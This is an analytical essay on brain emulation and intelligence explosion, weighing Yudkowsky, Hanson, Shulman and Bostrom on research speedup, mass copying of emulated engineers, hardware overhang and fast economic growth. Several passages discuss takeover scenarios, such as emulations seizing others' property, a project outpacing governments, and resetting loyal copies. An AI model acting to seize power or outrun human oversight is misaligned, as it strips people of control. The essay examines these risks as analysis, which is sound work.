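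Particle physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated. Much of medicine also has a low *p*, since faster thinking would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

Faster thinking would speed up some research on emulation but not all of it. A ten-year test of whether an altered mind stays sane speeds up with the researcher's thinking if the subject, who also runs on a computer, runs as fast as she does. Such a test belongs in the p/k part of the formula. Checks on shortcuts go more slowly, because developers have to compare the simplified emulation with a more detailed one, which needs more computing for every second of brain time. Work on tissue doesn't speed up at all, so recording a week of learning in a living animal still takes a week. Fast emulations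 could therefore improve the software of existing emulations much more quickly than they could fill gaps in the biology or scan new people.

Yudkowsky argues that *p* is high in most fields because most laboratories shut down overnight. If instruments were the scarce resource, as they are in astronomy, nobody would leave them idle while the researchers slept. This is good evidence about research at human speed. But a laboratory that uses its instruments eight hours a day could only triple those hours by running them all day and night, and researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would use up the extra time almost at once.

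He also expects fast researchers to put their effort into whatever holds them back. Nobody has had much reason to build very fast instruments while slow human brains were the limit. But he admits that building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so a lack of instruments could slow an intelligence explosion. He pictures a fast civilisation in a box with slow internet access, which would draw every inference it could from its data while it looked for quicker ways to act. Hutter accepts that a mind with more time per observation should make better decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information.

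Yudkowsky's main example of a way out of the box was protein structure prediction. He wrote that if pure thought could solve it, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted structures for most known proteins, but no one has built a molecular factory. This doesn't refute him, since he assumed a superintelligence would be using the predictions. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so its predictions did not come from thought alone.

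### One fast mind or many slow ones

One emulation running at 100 times human speed does as many hours of thinking as a hundred emulations running at human speed, but they would not get the same results. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, each of which takes a week at human speed and depends on the one before. The fast emulation finishes in three and a half days. The hundred slow ones need almost a year, because 99 of them have nothing useful to do until the other finishes the current step.

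Yudkowsky calls this quality serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another. The jet plane, for example, had to come after the internal combustion engine. Brains have far less serial depth than computers because a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. Whatever a person does in one second therefore takes no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. A faster emulation completes more of these steps in a day.

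He thinks human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He believes progress between 1970 and 2010 was no faster than between 1930 and 1970, though the number of scientists had grown enormously. This is an impression, and he says the sociology of science isn't his field. An extra decade also gives people time to build instruments, finish long experiments and train students, so we can't infer from the comparison what ten years of thought alone would be worth.

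The economists' equation for research effort supports the same conclusion, because its exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold. Making every researcher think a hundred times faster would not add duplication, so the thinking part of research would speed up by the full hundredfold.

Chess offers some evidence about the value of both more thinkers and faster thinking. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a team of volunteers over the internet, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move, and won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this to show how poorly human thought adds up across people, though he later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. On speed, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, graphed the best chess programs' ratings over more than 30 years.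 The ratings rose in a straight line while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. CITP treats this as a sign of weak returns, but chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 100 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so the graph can support the view that extra thinking brings weak returns or the view that it brings strong ones.

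### What insiders and outsiders would see

Hutter asks what would happen if a whole society of software minds sped up together with its virtual surroundings. To the insiders, colleagues would seem to answer as promptly as before and days would feel as long. They would notice the change only if they could observe the physical world, which would seem to slow down. Outsiders would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that possibly nobody would witness an intelligence explosion even if one happened.

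Hutter suggests that outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion. For emulations, this would be a fair test of whether anything but speed had changed. If the minds were still ordinary human ones, outsiders could understand any scene they watched. But they would fall far behind, since at 1,000 times human speed each day of recording contains almost three years of events. Hutter also expects outsiders to eventually see little but noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. An emulated society would start out speaking human languages, so this would happen later, if at all.

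Falling behind could be dangerous even if the emulations were no cleverer than the people outside. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, a government that took three months to respond would face a situation 250 subjective years old, or 15 months old if they ran at 5 times human speed. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan disputed Hanson's suggestion that emulations might leave ordinary people in peace as a kind of retired class. Caplan argued that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everyone else's property, the risk would be about 40% in a single calendar year, which implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson answered that he had never meant to offer as much reassurance as Caplan supposed.

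### A human mind over centuries

A 40-year career would take eight years at 5 times human speed and 15 days at 1,000 times. An emulation that ran at the higher speed for a calendar year would gain a thousand years of memories. No person has lived much past 120, so nobody knows whether a mind would still work well at 300. An emulation could leave out the diseases of old age, but it would keep learning with a fixed number of synapses and with learning rules that evolved for a single lifetime. New memories might crowd out old ones, or habits of thought might become harder to change.

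The owner could avoid the problem by retiring each emulation after a normal career and starting again from an earlier copy. The new copy would have to learn what its predecessor had found out, but at 1,000 times human speed, twenty years of training take about a week, so this would not slow research much. Retirement might even help research. Yudkowsky cites Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and emulations that never retired could hold back a field for a very long time.

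At 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour meeting with a biological colleague lasts six weeks. To avoid isolation, a researcher, like a simulated child, needs company at its own speed, which is expensive for the owner. Any biological person who remains in the process adds to the slow share in the formula. If human supervisors account for 1% of the time research takes at human speed, for example because they must approve each experiment, research can never go more than 100 times faster.

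An emulation's owner could pause it while it waits for instruments, so that it would not experience the wait or age during it. Yudkowsky jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Pausing would spare an emulation those subjective years, but it would not make the proteins arrive sooner.

### More of the same, but faster

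People were already debating in 1996 whether speed alone could take minds far beyond the human level. Hanson objected in a reply to Yudkowsky on the mailing list that computer power isn't the same as being smart. Another participant answered that the two didn't have to be the same, because greater speed would be enough once computers were as intelligent as people.

That would be true if a human-level mind could eventually understand anything. Yudkowsky rejects this idea, which he takes from a novel by Greg Egan. He says some people probably cannot learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand the subject. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he adds that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. On this view, a world of fast emulations would be "more of the same but faster".

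Thinking faster could have large consequences for research even without any gain in intelligence. Human-level minds produced all existing science and technology, and Yudkowsky grants that every future technology people can now imagine seems within their reach. Emulations that did a few centuries' worth of further research in a short time could therefore put the owners of that research far ahead of everyone else.

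How quickly they got there would depend on both *k* and *p*. At 5 times human speed, they would do a decade of research in two to three years, which is fast but not a hard takeoff. At 1,000 times human speed with *p* at 0.9, the same research would take a year, which still leaves governments some time to react. With *p* at 0.99, it would take 40 days, too little time for outsiders to respond. That would be the pace of a hard takeoff, but only in fields such as mathematics and software, and only on hardware that nobody knows how to build.

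The same formula would apply to AIs doing research. AI systems already do many tasks far more than five times as fast as people, so the slow share of research would limit them sooner. They have more to gain from thinking better, and speed can help them do that sooner. Chalmers imagines machines that need two subjective years to design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Twenty generations would take four years if manufacturing took no time, but 13 years if each machine spent six months in the factory.

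## Copying emulated researchers to make emulation cheaper

An owner with spare hardware could run more minds instead of faster ones. If those minds were experts on emulation, they could work on making emulation cheaper, and the savings would pay for more of them. Carl Shulman based an argument on this loop during the 2008 debate. His argument is the strongest case that emulations could take off without anyone redesigning a mind, because it requires only a very large number of emulated engineers with ordinary human abilities.

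### From thousands of engineers to millions of copies

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, imagines a billion-dollar project with thousands of scientists and engineers, some much better than others. They already have a working emulation and keep reducing its running cost. At some point an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, and the project no longer has a reason to hire people. Instead, the project can emulate one of its own engineers, run the emulation at high speed while it learns whatever it doesn't know, and then make many copies. From then on, progress depends on how many of these experts the project's hardware can run.

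Shulman describes the loop with three quantities:

- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent on improving emulation design.
- *h* is the hardware stock, the amount of computing hardware available to the project.
- *e*, the efficiency, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on *s*, because research makes emulation cheaper.

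The number of researchers at work is then *h* times *e*, and that is also the rate at which researcher-years accumulate:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

A project with 1,000 units of hardware that each run two researchers adds 2,000 researcher-years every year. If that work doubles *e*, the same machines add 4,000 a year.

Shulman treats *h* as fixed in the short run, but he expects the project to start by getting a lot of it. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, which he thinks would immediately run "many millions of copies" at human speed. The copies would be better researchers on average than the human staff, because the project would copy only its best people. If a private firm had the technology, he expects a government to seize it. A firm that escaped notice could sell music, games and books made by fast emulations, without saying who made them, and spend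 the profits on hardware. Or it could ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers.

He concludes that a small hardware stock might let diminishing returns use up each gain, while a large one would cause an intelligence explosion. He writes that steady doublings would require *e* to be a very specific function of *s*, and a different function for each value of *h*. Improvement would become very slow with much less hardware and explode with ten times more. One reader of the original post couldn't interpret this passage and asked for an explanation in equations.

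### What more hardware changes

In the growth rule, *e* is proportional to s^r, where *r* is the returns parameter, and Shulman's equation adds hardware to this rule. Ten times the hardware means ten times as many researchers at every level of efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes a tenth of the time. The ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same because it depends only on *r*.

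Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the first three doublings would take 12, 24 and 48 months. With ten times the hardware, they would take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. The project would become eight times as efficient in less than nine months instead of seven years, which would look very sudden from outside. But progress would then slow. The next doubling would take almost ten months, the one after that 19 months, and the tenth about 50 years.

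When *r* is 1, doublings are steady whatever *h* is, and only their length changes, so Shulman was wrong that steady doubling needs a different function for each hardware stock. But he was right about the pace, which determines whether a takeoff is hard. If steady doublings took 12 months and the project got ten times the hardware, it would become a thousand times as efficient in a year.

His claim about small and large hardware stocks also makes more sense if we count the human staff. If 5,000 people work alongside 100 emulations, doubling efficiency adds another 100 emulations and raises total research by about 2%. With a million emulations, doubling efficiency almost doubles total research. The loop therefore has little effect until emulations do a large share of the work, and how soon that happens depends on the hardware.

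Suppose the project has used 100,000 researcher-years to reach this point, for example 5,000 people working for 20 years. The table shows how long the copies alone would take to make emulation ten times cheaper if each copy does one researcher-year of work per year and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

| Copies at the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180 years | 23 years | 7 years |
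| 1 million | 22 months | 12 weeks | 25 days |
| 10 million | 9 weeks | 8 days | 2.5 days |

With a million copies, the first tenfold saving comes quickly at any of these values of *r*. The second would take 18 years if *r* is 0.5, another 12 weeks if *r* is 1, and eight days if *r* is 2. Nobody knows which value is closest, because there are no records of emulation costs from which to estimate *r*.

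The table favors Shulman's argument in two ways. First, it counts a researcher-year as equally useful whether a thousand people are working or ten million. Anders Sandberg doubts this, writing in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that 10,000 people working on AI for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. If λ, the exponent that adjusts for duplicated work, were 0.5, replacing 5,000 people with a million copies would speed up research about 14-fold instead of 200-fold.

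Energy research provides a little evidence on this. In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which surged after the 1979 oil crisis, with several measures of technical progress. She saw surprisingly little relationship between them, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. She described this as a first look at a single example, so it only suggests that a sudden increase in effort can have a modest effect.

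Shulman's equation also assumes that all the hardware runs researchers and none runs their experiments. To check a shortcut, the researchers have to compare it with a detailed emulation, which still needs as much hardware as before. If each detailed emulation occupies 20,000 H100s, a million H100s can run only 50 at a time, however little hardware each researcher needs. The project could record a detailed emulation once and reuse the recording for short tests. But even a million researchers can't shorten the long tests of whether a simplified mind stays sane. They could continue with untested versions of themselves, but they would risk building every later improvement on a mistake.

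### How many copies there would be

Everything so far depends on how many copies there are at the start. djbinder estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents would run 25 to 100 emulations. Even at 5 times human speed, they would do the work of at most 500 people, a small addition to a staff of thousands.

To run a million emulations on the same hardware, the project would have to make emulation 10,000 to 40,000 times more efficient. Running ten million, which is closer to Shulman's "many millions", would require a further tenfold improvement. Running at 5 times human speed would reduce these requirements at most fivefold.

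Shulman might reply that his argument starts later, once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. But that doesn't provide millions of copies either. If a senior engineer costs $200 an hour and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an emulation that needs 100 H100s costs the same as the engineer. A million H100-equivalents would then run 10,000 copies, twice the staff in the example above, and the first row of the table would apply. Running a million copies would cost $200 million an hour, or about $1.75 trillion a year.

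Even if an emulation costs less than an engineer, running millions of them could still be too expensive. Shulman's conclusion follows only if the project can get computing worth a substantial share of a large country's economy, or if the cost of running each emulation has fallen far below a human wage by the time copying starts.

In an exchange reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson pointed out that an emulated engineer who works on research can't earn money elsewhere, so her cost includes the revenue the project gives up. If outside firms would pay $200 an hour for her, she costs the project $200 an hour even if her hardware costs $50. Yudkowsky answered that the project would still get its researchers at wholesale prices while others paid retail. Hanson's point doesn't stop the loop, since copying still creates engineers who would not otherwise exist. But for the research to be worthwhile,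 the project has to expect more from it than from renting its engineers out.

### How much cheaper emulation could get

Whether the project could close a gap of 10,000-fold or more depends on how wasteful the first emulation is. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, but further savings to quickly become hard to find. He thought that a few key insights would bring large gains but that most of the progress would come from many small improvements. Under this forecast, *r* in the growth rule would start high and then fall. Shulman quotes the forecast with approval, but in a comment of his own he supposed a smaller gain for the copies, of "another order of magnitude of efficiency or so."

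If the easy savings amount to a factor of 1,000 and then stop, the loop ends with 1,000 times as many emulations as the hardware ran at first. A project that started with 25 to 100 emulations would finish with 25,000 to 100,000. A high *r* would only make it reach that number sooner. With Shulman's factor of ten, it would finish with 250 to 1,000 emulations and would still need most of its human staff.

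Also, the 2026 estimate already includes some of the easy savings, so a project can't make them again. Hanson measured from an overly detailed first emulation, whereas djbinder's shortcuts cut the number of chips needed for arithmetic more than fortyfold.

Memory use is harder to cut. In djbinder's middle case, one emulation of a brain with about 170 trillion synapses takes up 2 petabytes. A hundredfold cut would leave about one bit per synapse. To break even at today's prices, the emulation would have to fit on 100 H100s, which is about 0.4 bits per synapse. To run a million emulations on a million H100s, each emulation would have to fit on one H100, with one bit for more than 250 synapses.

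Programmers who only stored each synapse more compactly would reach the limit of compression long before they got from 100 emulations to a million. They would have to leave out most of the synapses or replace whole circuits with something smaller that does the same job, and for that they would need to know what the circuits do. Yudkowsky's doubt about savings without understanding is strongest here. Leaving out surplus detail, with help from cheaper hardware, might get an emulation to the break-even point, but it would probably not get a project to a million emulations.

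A much more compact mind may be possible in principle. Bostrom (2014) mentions in *Superintelligence* an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, which would fit in a single H100's memory several hundred times over. The estimate excludes the circuitry that does the thinking, and it doesn't help locate those bits among 170 trillion synapses.

Better hardware could close part of the gap. Chips designed for emulation could use cheaper kinds of memory, for example, and Bostrom suggests that customised chips might bring a one-off gain of 10 to 100 times. If so, software would have to supply a factor of 100 to 4,000 to reach a million emulations, which is within Hanson's range. But the chips would take years to design and manufacture, and the gain wouldn't come from the software loop that Shulman described.

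Copies of one engineer start with identical synapses, so they could also save storage by sharing one stored brain and storing only each copy's changes separately. This would work best for copies that do a short task and are then deleted, since they have little time to diverge. Longer research projects need copies that keep learning, and nobody has tested how quickly the separate records would grow.

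### Before and after the first emulation

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to plummet once a human emulation works, because he thinks the remaining work could be much easier. Before that point, a project has to solve very large problems in scanning and in turning images into a model, perhaps with hundreds of scanning machines running in parallel. Afterwards, the main task is to adjust algorithms and data structures.

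He lists several improvements that become possible at that point. Programmers can tidy the code and look for simpler models of neurons that preserve what matters. The project can scan more people with different talents. Managers can also learn to organise workers whom they can copy, reset and run at different speeds.

In Bostrom's account, progress later gets harder again, once programmers have removed the worst inefficiencies and tested the most promising variations, and managers have made the easy organisational changes. New scans add little because the project can train copies of the same person in different fields, and Bostrom thinks a single scanned brain might even be enough. Politics could slow progress if emulations or their supporters win limits on copying and experiments, or speed it up if competition removes any initial restraint.

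Bostrom's view is close to Hanson's forecast of easy gains followed by hard ones, and he has no more data for it than Hanson had. Easy early gains are plausible, though for a reason Bostrom doesn't give. Modellers could fit simpler models to the complete records from a working emulation as often as they liked. They would be fitting a simulation instead of a brain, but that is enough to reduce the computing power the simulation needs.

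On the other hand, a human emulation would probably not be the project's first. Engineers who had already emulated a mouse would have had years to improve their code, and most of those improvements would carry over. They would also have learned which details a neuron model can omit, at least in mice. The more a project learns before it first emulates a human, the fewer easy ways remain to reduce the computation afterward. Bostrom expects a mouse emulation to show fairly precisely how far away a human one is, so the project would have time to prepare.

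### Hardware that accumulates while the software is late

The number of copies at the start also depends on when the first emulation arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. According to Sandberg's summary, if researchers work out the software early, the first human-level AI will need about as much hardware as any project can afford. Little will be left to run more copies, and growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software takes much longer, hardware will be cheaper by the time it works, and its developers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg calls the surplus a "hardware overhang" and notes that it applies to brain emulations too.

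The table is a rough calculation for emulations based on Djbinder's figures. It uses the middle case of $40,000 an hour at human speed and assumes that hardware costs halve every three years, that the software gets no more efficient, and that the project has $100 billion a year to spend.

| When the first emulation runs | Cost per hour | Copies running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $40,000 | about 290 |
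| In 21 years | about $310 | about 37,000 |
| In 41 years | about $3 | about 3.7 million |

Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human model is roughly 21 years, but he thinks it could easily take another 20 years or more. A 20-year delay would increase the number of copies on the first day a hundredfold. This result depends heavily on how fast hardware costs fall. Bostrom cites a historical rate of costs halving about every 18 months, and at that rate an hour would cost about $2.40 after 21 years. If costs stopped falling, the delay would make no difference.

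Shulman's premise is therefore plausible if emulation arrives late. A project that got its first emulation in the 2060s might be able to run millions of copies at once, each costing far less than a human engineer. If easy software improvements then made emulation a further 100 times more efficient, the same hardware could run 370 million copies instead of 3.7 million, perhaps within weeks if *r* were 1 or more and testing didn't slow the work. Bostrom adds that cheap computing would probably have made the developers careless about efficiency, leaving more for the copies to improve.

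Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think a lot depends on computer security. If processor time is easy to steal, a project's budget would no longer limit how much hardware it could use.

The size of the surplus would depend on which requirement is met last. In a later simulation of how emulation might emerge, Sandberg assumes that it needs enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy that power, and an adequate scanner. If computing power arrives last, there is no surplus. James Miller expected something like this in 2008. He argued that the first emulation might run on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, because the prestige of being first would lead some group to build one at a loss. In his example, a group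 with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Everyone would then have years of warning before emulations were cheap enough to matter to the economy.

The evidence in 2026 weighs against Miller's scenario. Running one emulation for a thousand hours would cost between $20 million and $80 million at djbinder's prices. Governments and large companies could already afford Miller's demonstration, but they lack the scan and the fitted model. Unless the computing estimate is far too low, hardware will not be the last requirement met, and it will probably keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone can use it to run an emulation.

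Grace objects to the idea of a surplus more generally. She finds it odd that a project would reach human level without already using as much hardware as it could, if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software. She adds that any surplus can be used only once. The first objection is stronger for AI than for emulation, because a larger computer can improve a mediocre AI system but can't supply a missing scan. The second applies to both. Using the surplus advances a project a long way at once, but the outcome then depends again on *r* and on how quickly anyone can make more chips.

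The project would also have to capture the surplus. Bostrom expects twice the money to buy twice the computers in the short term. But if several firms can run emulations, they will bid up the price of computing until another copy costs about as much as it earns. If only one project had the technology, it might pay less, since nobody else could put the computers to such valuable use. Bostrom also notes that a program that runs on a desktop computer is far cheaper to copy than one that needs a supercomputer. For a million dollars, a project could run thousands of copies of a desktop program, while a thousand copies of djbinder's emulation would cost $350 billion a year.

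### Copying AI systems instead

The AI version of this argument is now more familiar. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that hundreds of millions of AGIs could do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less, for a gain of at least 100,000-fold. Salamon (2011) argued earlier that if software is holding AI back, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level systems much faster than people.

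AI starts in a far better position. Chan and colleagues estimated that a leading company's hardware could run several million expert AI researchers, about as many as Shulman assumed for emulations, and their estimate requires no future savings. The company would already have the hardware, because it could run the copies on the very large cluster it had used to train the model. Emulation doesn't require a training cluster, so its builders might succeed without having enough machines to run millions of copies.

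Savings are also worth more to an AI company than to an emulation project. The company can use them to get better AI researchers as well as more of them, whereas cheaper emulation only gives the project more copies of the same engineers.

AI copies may also share what they learn more easily than emulations. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knows what any of them learned in the last hour. He says the first emulations couldn't do this because their memories would not be in a standard format. If one emulated engineer discovers something, she has to explain it to the others, or the project has to replace them with copies of her and lose whatever they had learned separately. With millions of engineers, explaining discoveries would take up a lot of their working time.

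The onset could be more abrupt for emulations in one respect, because a human emulation has no useful half-finished version that would give companies a reason to buy hardware early. AI companies have put each generation of models to work as soon as it was useful, so spending on hardware has grown along with ability and less spare hardware is left for the next advance. But the machines that Shulman wanted to take over would probably already be running AI systems, and an emulated engineer would have to do more valuable research per hour of computing than the AI researchers she displaced.

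## Whether one project would pull ahead or the whole economy would grow

Shulman's loop runs inside one project, which keeps its emulated researchers and their discoveries to itself. Hanson thought rivals would be too close behind for this to work. He expected emulations to transform the world economy within a few years, but he thought many owners would share the gains and none would be able to take over.

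### Why the leader might be only a year ahead

Hanson's 2008 post *Emulations Go Foom* starts with what investors would do. An emulation that costs more to run than any human worker would have little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most people's wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. In his scenario, most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

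News of the first working emulation brings heavy investment to rival projects. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the rivals to be using similar methods already, which would let them copy the winning one without starting again. He therefore doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader's emulation is also still too expensive to be much use, and another project may be the first to make one cheap. Hanson expects most savings to come from many small improvements, so a rival could miss one key insight and still compete.

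Hanson thinks the leading project would also find the revenue from selling emulations irresistible once they cost much less than the wages of some profession, even if sales made leaks more likely. Customers and regulators might need months or years to accept the product, which would give competitors more time.

Hanson supports this by arguing that leads in history have been smaller when others could copy the improvement. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees couldn't acquire improvements to the human brain. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours, who could watch and copy them. He allows that a country leading in emulation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more.

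Hanson's example of a team that tried to pull ahead by improving its own tools is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart's group, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use such tools to build better ones, but the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to improve the abilities of the people using them. A mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing, whereas cheaper emulation directly gives an emulation project more engineers, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about Shulman's loop than about office software.

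Emulation research in 2026 does spread to other groups, mostly because academics publish it. Eon Systems built on the Berkeley group's fly model, and programmers connected the Google and Janelia map to video games within days. A project that expected to earn trillions would presumably stop publishing. It might also have fewer rivals than Hanson assumed, since Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human model is tens of billions of dollars. A rival that learned the method would still have to scan a brain, which requires slow work on tissue. The one-year figure is therefore a guess, and the lead could well be longer.

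### How fast an emulation economy would grow

Hanson expects emulations to speed up growth mainly because they would end the shortage of workers. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and people take many years to raise and educate. Factories could produce emulated workers as quickly as any other equipment. According to the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, emulations' ability to think faster than people should add little to growth. Hanson estimates that the new economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years today.

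Part of this estimate comes from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides the human past into three periods of roughly steady growth, separated by sudden accelerations.

| Period | Time to double | Acceleration over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

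Hanson writes that if the next acceleration is also between 60- and 250-fold, the economy will double every week to every month. His own numbers give a slower range of about three weeks to three months, which is the current doubling time of 15 years divided by 250 and by 60. That range fits better with his later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the economy "may double every few months or faster" after a transition lasting about a decade.

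Two past accelerations are very little to extrapolate from. The figures for hunters and farmers describe population or rough reconstructions of output, and the hunters' growth rate is an average over two million years, calculated from population estimates for the beginning and the end. Hanson concedes that the evidence becomes more speculative the further back it goes. The pattern would also predict the same growth rate from any invention that started a new period, so we can't use it to judge whether emulation is such an invention.

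He also bases the estimate on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods. If factories can make everything the economy needs, including the hardware that runs its workers, the economy can double about as often as the factories can copy themselves. But the time a factory takes to produce its own mass is a poor measure of how fast it can copy itself. A workshop may make its own weight in steel brackets within weeks, yet a growing economy also needs more steelworks, power stations and chip factories, and a tonne of chips takes far more equipment to make than a tonne of brackets.

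*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US input-output data, which record what each industry buys from the others. In the first part, an economy that automates all work but makes no other technical progress takes at least about a year to double, or about two years if people consume a moderate share of what it produces. The calculation allows for construction delays and resource depletion, and it agrees with several earlier estimates, including one Hanson published in 2001. The third part shortens the minimum to between four and eight months by assuming cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the most economical production methods in US records since 1947.

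Estimates of robot growth lead to a similar conclusion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, and tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. In its account, the doubling time falls to days or weeks only much later, when very small machines can build almost any structure. These estimates are for AI, and an emulation economy would probably grow more slowly at first because its factories would have to produce far more computing hardware for each worker.

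Caplan thinks even these rates are too high. In a post for Econlib (2016), he predicted that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI, because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, though he didn't name a specific one. Yudkowsky asked in reply which bottleneck no amount of technology could remove. He suggested molecular nanotechnology and advanced protein engineering as ways around the obvious ones, but nobody has built these technologies. The input-output estimates don't rely on unnamed bottlenecks or unbuilt technologies, but they give the fastest growth that production methods allow and leave out the planning disputes and legal delays that Caplan presumably had in mind.

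Whether the economy doubles every few weeks or every year matters for whether there is a hard takeoff. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year, and biological people could hardly keep up with it even if no emulated mind had become more intelligent. If the economy doubled every year, growth would still be extraordinary, but governments would have time to pass laws about it.

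A head start also matters more when growth is faster. The table shows how many times larger a project would be than an otherwise equal rival that started later, if each could grow at the new rate by itself.

| Doubling time | Rival starts three months later | Rival starts a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 20 times | about 170,000 times |
| One month | 8 times | about 4,000 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
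| One year | 1.2 times | 2 times |

Hanson doesn't think a leading project could grow alone. It has to buy chips, electricity and buildings from other firms, so some of its gains go to suppliers who also serve its competitors. In his account, the fast growth also begins only after emulations are cheap and on sale, by which time several projects have them. If the leader could grow alone, his year-long lead and doubling time of a few weeks would give it an overwhelming advantage. His prediction of a shared boom therefore depends more on trade than on the length of the lead. A government that took over much of a country's computing hardware, as Shulman imagined, would depend less on trade.

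### Copies of one loyal person

Shulman objected that information leaks because people in a project want different things, and that copying could remove most of these differences. If the first project copied only a few able people who shared an ideology, all its researchers would start with exactly the same aims. Shulman thought this would make it easy to form cartels more united and far larger than any in history.

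He pointed out that some companies keep technical secrets for months or longer, and that armed forces keep them for much longer when their staff support the cause. In his account, the Manhattan Project failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. It was better at keeping the secret from Nazi Germany, which few of them wanted to help.

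Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. Twins are an imperfect comparison, because copies also share every memory up to the moment of copying. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to trust other copies of the same person more than people now trust their families or identical twins. But he also expects shifting coalitions of these clans of copies to dominate the politics of firms and cities, which is far from one united group running the world.

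Shulman called the assumption of profit-seeking "a big if" because he expected governments to take over any private project and copy people chosen for loyalty. Even a chief executive might prefer to copy close friends and relatives. Hanson compared such talk to "crazy paranoid rants" and argued that people who expect total war are more likely to cause one. He saw emulation as one of many technologies that displace competitors by being cheaper, and expected firms and countries to adopt it to make money.

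In his 2010 paper, Shulman explains how a project could keep its copies loyal. It would test a saved emulation in staged situations and inspect its software directly. It would then run copies for a short time and replace each one with a fresh copy from the same file, before experience could change its aims. He calls a group whose members accept being replaced in this way a superorganism. To show that some people might accept it, he cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The survey is weak evidence about how an emulation would behave with an hour left to run. Shulman partly recognises this, and suggests that the best candidates would also have values they were willing to die for, like a soldier's.

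A superorganism would also have an advantage in business. The developer of a more productive emulation can profit from it only if users limit how much they copy it, because unlimited copying would drive wages down to the cost of the hardware. Most owners would need patents and courts to enforce such limits, but Shulman expects the members of a superorganism to restrain themselves. He also thinks two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's territory and reset them regularly to keep them from taking secrets home.

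Hanson answered the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that evolution and human organisations achieve shared values much more on small scales than on large ones. Members of a family or a firm, for example, have more in common than the citizens of a country. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, for instance because they know different things. He grants that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to work together, but he sees no reason for this to extend to the whole world.

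He objects more specifically that resetting copies stops them from learning. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A project that keeps returning to a single saved version gets a worker who is reasonably good at everything but worse at each task than a specialist. He also suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

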